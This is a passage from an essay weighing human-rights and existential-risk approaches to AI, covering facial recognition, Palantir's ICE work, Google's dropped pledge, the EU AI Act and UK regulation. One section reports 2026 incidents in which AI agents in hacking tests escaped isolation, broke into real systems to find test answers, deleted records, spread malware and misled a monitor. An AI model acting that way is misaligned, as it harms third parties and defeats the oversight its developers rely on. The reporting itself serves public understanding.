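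The point about accountability carries over much better, because an agency that expects an outside audit has a reason to be careful whether it is running a face search or training a frontier model. Brauner and Chan want independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, more public control over computing power and data, and more money for making AI safe and studying its social effects. Mahmoudi and Wisniak's demands overlap with at least the first of these. Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and don't claim that one can replace the other.

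### AlgorithmWatch puts accountability first

AlgorithmWatch takes a position close to Mahmoudi's but is clearer about the long term. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, and agree that future people matter. They still want governments to begin with accountability for existing systems. One of their reasons is that human-rights abuses can weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any large threat, including an existential one.

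They also try to explain why the two agendas clash by criticizing longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of preventing extinction. If one counts all the people who might ever live, the expected benefit is so large that it outweighs any present injustice. Someone who reasons this way will always put existential risk ahead of police abuses, however severe, whereas a rights-based view doesn't allow present injustice to be accepted in exchange for that expected benefit.

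This is a good objection to some longtermists, but one can worry about extinction without counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive now, about eight billion people, amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Caring about that risk doesn't commit anyone to violating rights either, since a government can both ban face scans at protests and regulate frontier models.

So a lot depends on whether we should take the 1% seriously. Loi and colleagues think such numbers are falsely precise. You can work out a coin's odds by tossing it many times, but estimates of AI catastrophe come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened. That is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but it doesn't show that the true figure is close to zero.

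### What makes a risk speculative?

When Amnesty's staff call existential risk "speculative", they might mean that it hasn't happened yet, or that nobody has good grounds for predicting it. Only the second would be much of an objection, because Amnesty itself campaigns to prevent harms before they happen. For example, an Amnesty opinion piece that Common Dreams ran around the start of 2024 asked governments to protect people from "the present and future harms of AI".

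Mahmoudi also reasons about the future. Facial recognition that never makes a mistake doesn't exist, but Mahmoudi called it "a very real scenario that we have to consider". Mahmoudi starts from the NYPD's record of stopping mostly Black and Hispanic people and asks what the same department would do with a better tool. People who worry about extinction start from the growing abilities of AI systems and ask whether humans could still control much more capable ones. They have had far less to go on than Mahmoudi, who can draw on an institution's decades of records, because the systems they fear don't exist yet.

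That is a real advantage, but institutions also change. The NYPD recorded about 686,000 stops in 2011, roughly fifty times as many as in 2019. Anyone who had projected the 2011 figure forward, assuming better technology, would have greatly overestimated the number of stops, but would have been right about who the police would keep stopping.

Mahmoudi also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the technology. In the first part of the podcast for MIT Sloan Management Review, he said that AI systems should be tested for their possible effects on society and human rights "before they're even entertained as being rolled out". Applied to the most capable models, that rule would lead to something close to the pause letter's proposal. A critic could reject the comparison on the grounds that there is good evidence for the harms of policing but not for the dangers of superhuman AI. The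 disagreement would then be about the evidence for a particular danger, and calling the danger speculative doesn't settle it.

Others have objected to using the word "speculative" to rank risks. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of forecasters at AI Futures Project, argues against creating a category of "speculative risk" and then giving it low priority. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial calling for an end to talk of AI doomsday, sums up a common answer: the bigger the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Brauner and Chan add that twenty years is not a long time, and that people regularly plan that far ahead for climate change.

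Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the quarrel to different views of how likely AI is to escape human control. Mahmoudi and Wisniak don't discuss that probability, which is the biggest gap in their reply.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

More evidence has emerged since they wrote. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises got out of their isolated environment and reached the internet. According to Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* (2026), the agents shared techniques with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to their tests. They ran code on dozens of servers and accessed a limited amount of private data.

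Anthropic then checked its own records and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. It later found a fourth incident. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

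Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it judged that the models had been misaligned, meaning that their own conduct was at fault as well as the set-up. They had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5's behavior did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

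These events are documented, so part of the case for existential risk no longer depends on thought experiments. Developers have built capable systems that take harmful actions nobody authorised, and Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal this behaviour. One of its newer monitoring tools would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

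The incidents still fall far short of proving that AI could cause extinction. The OpenAI agents were trying to get test answers. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, and in one case the model stopped when it identified its target as real. An argument from these incidents to extinction has to assume much greater abilities, goals that set AI against people in general, and a failure to stop it in time.

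Mahmoudi has apparently made no public statement about the incidents, or about existential risk since they came to light. Amnesty did address the makers of such models earlier in the year. In *Unlawful by design* (2026), published in May, it argued on privacy and discrimination grounds, as in its earlier work, that generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping conflict with human-rights law.

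Privacy International, which also works on surveillance and rights, has treated the break-ins as a question of who should be held accountable when an agent gets into someone else's system on its own. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to intentionally gain access to a computer knowing that one has no permission. A person who did what the OpenAI agents did could face prosecution. But the agents aren't people, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not anticipate what the agents would do, so it is unclear whether anyone had the intention and knowledge that the offence requires.

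## Who should answer for AI harms, and how?

Marlena Wisniak and Mahmoudi want governments to hold AI's makers and users to existing human-rights law. In Just Security, they argue that AI does not necessarily require new rights or a new approach to governance, especially where it only does something familiar faster and to more people. If a welfare office wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, it breaches the same right whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

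The editors who introduced the series for Just Security thought AI might call for new rights, such as a right to have a human make a decision. Both sides could still support similar legislation, because the human-rights treaties don't specify what a developer must test or whom it must compensate.

If a city wanted software to flag possible benefit fraud, Wisniak and Mahmoudi's proposals would require due diligence throughout the software's life. The developer and the city would have to consult claimants and give them enough information and money to take part properly. The city would have to be open about using the software. Anyone wrongly flagged could go to a court or an oversight body, which could hold the developer or the city liable.

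Wisniak and Mahmoudi treat transparency as the basis for the rest, since people can't easily challenge a decision if they don't know how an agency made it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet set out what this transparency should consist of. They don't say how to divide liability between a developer and an agency, which the two would often dispute in court.

### Refusing a technology

Due diligence makes sense for a tool that can be fixed. A city can try to correct a biased fraud score, for example. But no repair would let police look for one face in a crowd without scanning everyone else's. That is why Mahmoudi and other campaigners have sought full bans on facial recognition for surveillance.

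Wisniak and Mahmoudi also draw on Chellis Glendinning, an American psychologist who published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* in 1990. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s because employers were using them to undercut skilled labour. Glendinning praised them for challenging laissez-faire capitalism, and wrote that neo-Luddites oppose only technologies that destroy lives and communities. The manifesto nevertheless called for dismantling computer technologies, along with nuclear power and television.

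Wisniak and Mahmoudi want something less sweeping. In Just Security, they quote with approval a proposal by Joana Varon, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Timnit Gebru for small AI models that local groups would build for particular tasks, using data people had agreed to share. They take from Glendinning only the case for refusing particular uses.

They don't say who would decide which uses are "unwelcome". This matters because many voters may welcome face scans that are used mostly on other people. The necessity and proportionality test is a better basis for a ban because it protects a minority even when the majority likes the technology.

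Mahmoudi favours starting with bans in individual cities. Amnesty's Ban the Scan campaign against facial recognition began in New York in 2021, two years after San Francisco barred its own agencies from using the technology. A city council can control its police department directly, and residents can show the council which streets the cameras cover. But a ban on the NYPD's use of facial recognition would not bind federal immigration agents working in the city.

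### Palantir, Babel Street and a deported student

In August 2025, Amnesty International (2025) said that two companies' AI tools enabled constant mass monitoring of people in the United States, often to target non-citizens. Amnesty's Erika Guevara-Rosas told CP24 that this had led to "a host of human rights violations" (*Rights group says US uses AI to target pro-Palestinian protesters*, 2025).

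Babel Street's Babel X searches social media and other online sources for information about people. Palantir's ImmigrationOS helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) manage deportations. According to procurement documents quoted by Amnesty International, ICE wanted ImmigrationOS to help choose whom to arrest, to track in near real time people who leave the country on their own, and to manage cases from identification to removal. The contract was worth $30 million, and ICE wanted a prototype by 25 September 2025.

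Amnesty was concerned about "Catch and Revoke", a US government effort to cancel the visas of foreigners, including students who had protested over Gaza. In its letter to Palantir that July, it said the effort combined social-media monitoring, visa tracking and automated threat assessment, and that ImmigrationOS had matching capabilities.

Palantir replied that it did not provide the operating system for Catch and Revoke, which the State Department led, and that its work with ICE did not enable the monitoring of student activists. It said it knew of no documents showing that its software gathered social-media posts, and complained about Amnesty International's research standards. Amnesty then removed its references to ImmigrationOS having open-source capabilities, meaning that it could collect public information such as social-media posts, but maintained that Palantir was implicated because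 ICE carries out the arrests.

That was a significant concession, because social-media monitoring was central to the claimed match. It is still serious that Palantir supplies deportation-targeting software to an agency that was arresting students for their opinions. But the correspondence does not show that ImmigrationOS picked out any particular student. In a 2025 trial over these arrests, Peter Hatch, a Homeland Security official, testified that most of the names analysts examined came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists, so the government could have found those students without any AI.

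Amnesty International listed the rights at stake as privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly, equality and liberty. The United States owes most of these to non-citizens too, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers everyone on a state's territory. A government may decide which foreigners can stay, but it may not use that power to punish peaceful speech. It must also let a lawfully present foreigner contest an expulsion, unless compelling reasons of national security require otherwise.

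The companies have a lesser responsibility. Under the UN Guiding Principles, they should investigate how customers might use their products to violate rights, press those customers to stop, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. Palantir said that a contractor should not set government policy and that walking away from contentious work does not lead to better outcomes. Amnesty agreed with the first point but asked for risk assessments and contractual safeguards that would support the second.

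Palantir's history makes its position harder to defend. In 2020 it told Amnesty that it had "purposefully declined" contracts with ICE's deportation branch during the first Trump administration because it shared Amnesty's concern about serious violations. In 2025 it acknowledged that its new work directly served that branch. Palantir had therefore once treated judging such work as part of a contractor's role, and it did not explain to Amnesty why the risk had become acceptable.

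A student whom ICE deported for protesting would have several possible remedies, none of them easy:

- **Return.** The student could ask a federal appeals court to overturn the removal order, normally within 30 days of the order. A student still in detention could ask a judge for release. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student, got out this way in May 2025, after more than six weeks.
- **Compensation.** Federal law sharply limits lawsuits over the government's decisions to deport people. A claim against Palantir or Babel Street would require evidence that its software had contributed to the arrest, which the student probably wouldn't have.
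- **An international complaint.** The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN committee overseeing the covenant. The student could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, but Washington treats its recommendations as non-binding.
- **Mediation with the company.** The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies allow complaints to a national contact point. It can offer mediation but can't order a company to pay. The American contact point has been part of the State Department, the same department that led Catch and Revoke.

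Mandatory transparency would help most with compensation, because the student could find out whether either tool had played a part. The student would still have lost the weeks in detention and the term at university.

### Google drops its pledge

Google, like Palantir, took up work it had once turned down. In 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. It dropped the promise on 4 February 2025, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). Google argued that businesses and governments needed to work together on AI that "supports national security".

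In a statement for Amnesty International, Mahmoudi responded that Google had set a "dangerous precedent". Mahmoudi said the change would let Google sell technology for mass surveillance and for software that generates targets and speeds up decisions to kill. Mahmoudi urged Google to restore the commitment and asked states to adopt binding rules, warning against "the facade of self-regulation perpetuated by tech companies".

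Google's 2018 promise had some value, since the company did decline to renew the Maven contract. But it lasted less than seven years, and outsiders had no way to enforce it. Repealing a law would at least require a public vote.

Amnesty supports an international treaty on autonomous weapons, but the countries investing most in these weapons have the least reason to join one. Google's argument would influence them too, because governments are least willing to accept outside limits on matters of national security.

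### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use requires a national law that permits it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

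Wisniak and Mahmoudi wrote in Just Security that recent AI laws and agreements, including the EU AI Act, either lack real enforcement power or exempt the most harmful uses. The first criticism is hard to sustain against the Act's bans, since a company that breaks them can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The second is stronger, because the Act's exceptions would probably let police scan a whole march for suspects in violent crimes. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an army checkpoint like those in Hebron.

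The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded images, like the one that led the NYPD to Derrick Ingram. The Act classes these searches as high-risk, so developers and police must meet requirements such as keeping records and having people oversee the system. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

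The European Commission had argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards weren't ready. That is a reasonable concern for a small developer. The delay also means that for another 16 months, police and welfare agencies can keep using systems the EU itself considers high-risk without meeting those duties.

### Should states ban today's chatbots?

Amnesty International wants to go much further than the EU. Its May 2026 briefing, *Violations in the Shell*, calls on states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping. It defines such scraping as collecting training data in bulk from the web without safeguards against capturing personal data people haven't consented to share. The systems it examines include ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney.

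The argument starts from the UN human rights office's position that people keep some right to privacy in what they share publicly. Someone who posts family photographs for friends has not agreed to let a company train an image generator on them. Collecting such material therefore has to pass the necessity and proportionality test, and Amnesty says indiscriminate collection on this scale can't. It points to reports that up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT came from Common Crawl, a huge archive of scraped web pages. Amnesty also argues that developers chose this method and could have built smaller, specialised models instead.

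A critic could fairly call the ban unworkable. Amnesty International itself says that most large commercial systems "cannot function without web scraping". Filtering every personal detail out of billions of pages is probably impossible, so a strict ban would remove the most popular chatbots. Small models can't do everything people use those chatbots for, and they wouldn't necessarily solve the privacy problem, because developers train many of them on web text too.

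The briefing's scope is odd as well. It covers a chatbot but not a word processor with an added generative AI feature, even if both run on the same model. If scraping is the violation, the product a company puts the model into shouldn't matter.

Amnesty's other recommendations are easier to defend. It wants companies to disclose how they collect and process data, assess the effects on human rights before deployment, and offer people a way to complain. OpenAI told Amnesty that it excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data and trains its models not to answer requests for private information. Amnesty did not verify these claims. A disclosure law would let a regulator check them without first cutting off access to ChatGPT.

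### When AI advances rights

Sarah Shirazyan and Miranda Sissons, who work at Meta but wrote in a personal capacity, argue in Just Security's *AI's Potential to Advance Human Rights* that the debate pays too little attention to AI's benefits. They think AI could strengthen every human right. For example, translation models that handle 200 languages give more people access to information, and smart glasses can read text aloud to blind people.

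Shirazyan and Sissons say the glasses can also recognise faces. That makes them a useful test of how far a ban should go. A blind person whose glasses identify friends who have agreed to it gains independence without having a crowd's faces checked for the police. If the glasses identified strangers, they would raise much the same privacy problem as a police camera. A law could allow the glasses to identify consenting friends but forbid them from identifying strangers.

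The two sides disagree more directly about content moderation. Shirazyan and Sissons say that Meta's initial tests suggest language models could enforce its rules better than its existing software, and that automation could reduce human bias. Amnesty International warns that such models could mistranslate posts and censor people who write in languages less common in the training data. Independent tests in those languages would help settle this, and Meta's early results can't replace them. Shirazyan and Sissons accept that AI needs safeguards, including bias audits and consultation with outside groups, but Wisniak and Mahmoudi would make consultation compulsory.

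### Testing systems before release

Remedies usually come after the harm, but in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, proposed letting a regulator act earlier. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry that received more than 70 written submissions. In the accompanying announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily.

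The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI bill that would require advance approval for systems posing a high risk to human rights, ban some uses outright and create a single regulator. The committee also takes a position on liability, which Wisniak and Mahmoudi leave open. It says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a risk. It would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

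This works well for a hidden bias in a hiring tool, which the developer is best placed to find, but less well when a police force uses accurate software against protesters, because the police could most easily stop that use. Testing before release might not reveal the problem, so a regulator would need to examine the planned use as well as the software.

Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the committee's proposed bans would extend to very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. Many people worried about extinction also want this measure, which here came from a human-rights inquiry.

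The government's response was due by 14 November 2026. It had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which representatives of ten organisations signed. They want a bill that contains no exemptions weakening the protection of rights. That would presumably rule out a national-security exemption as broad as the EU's.
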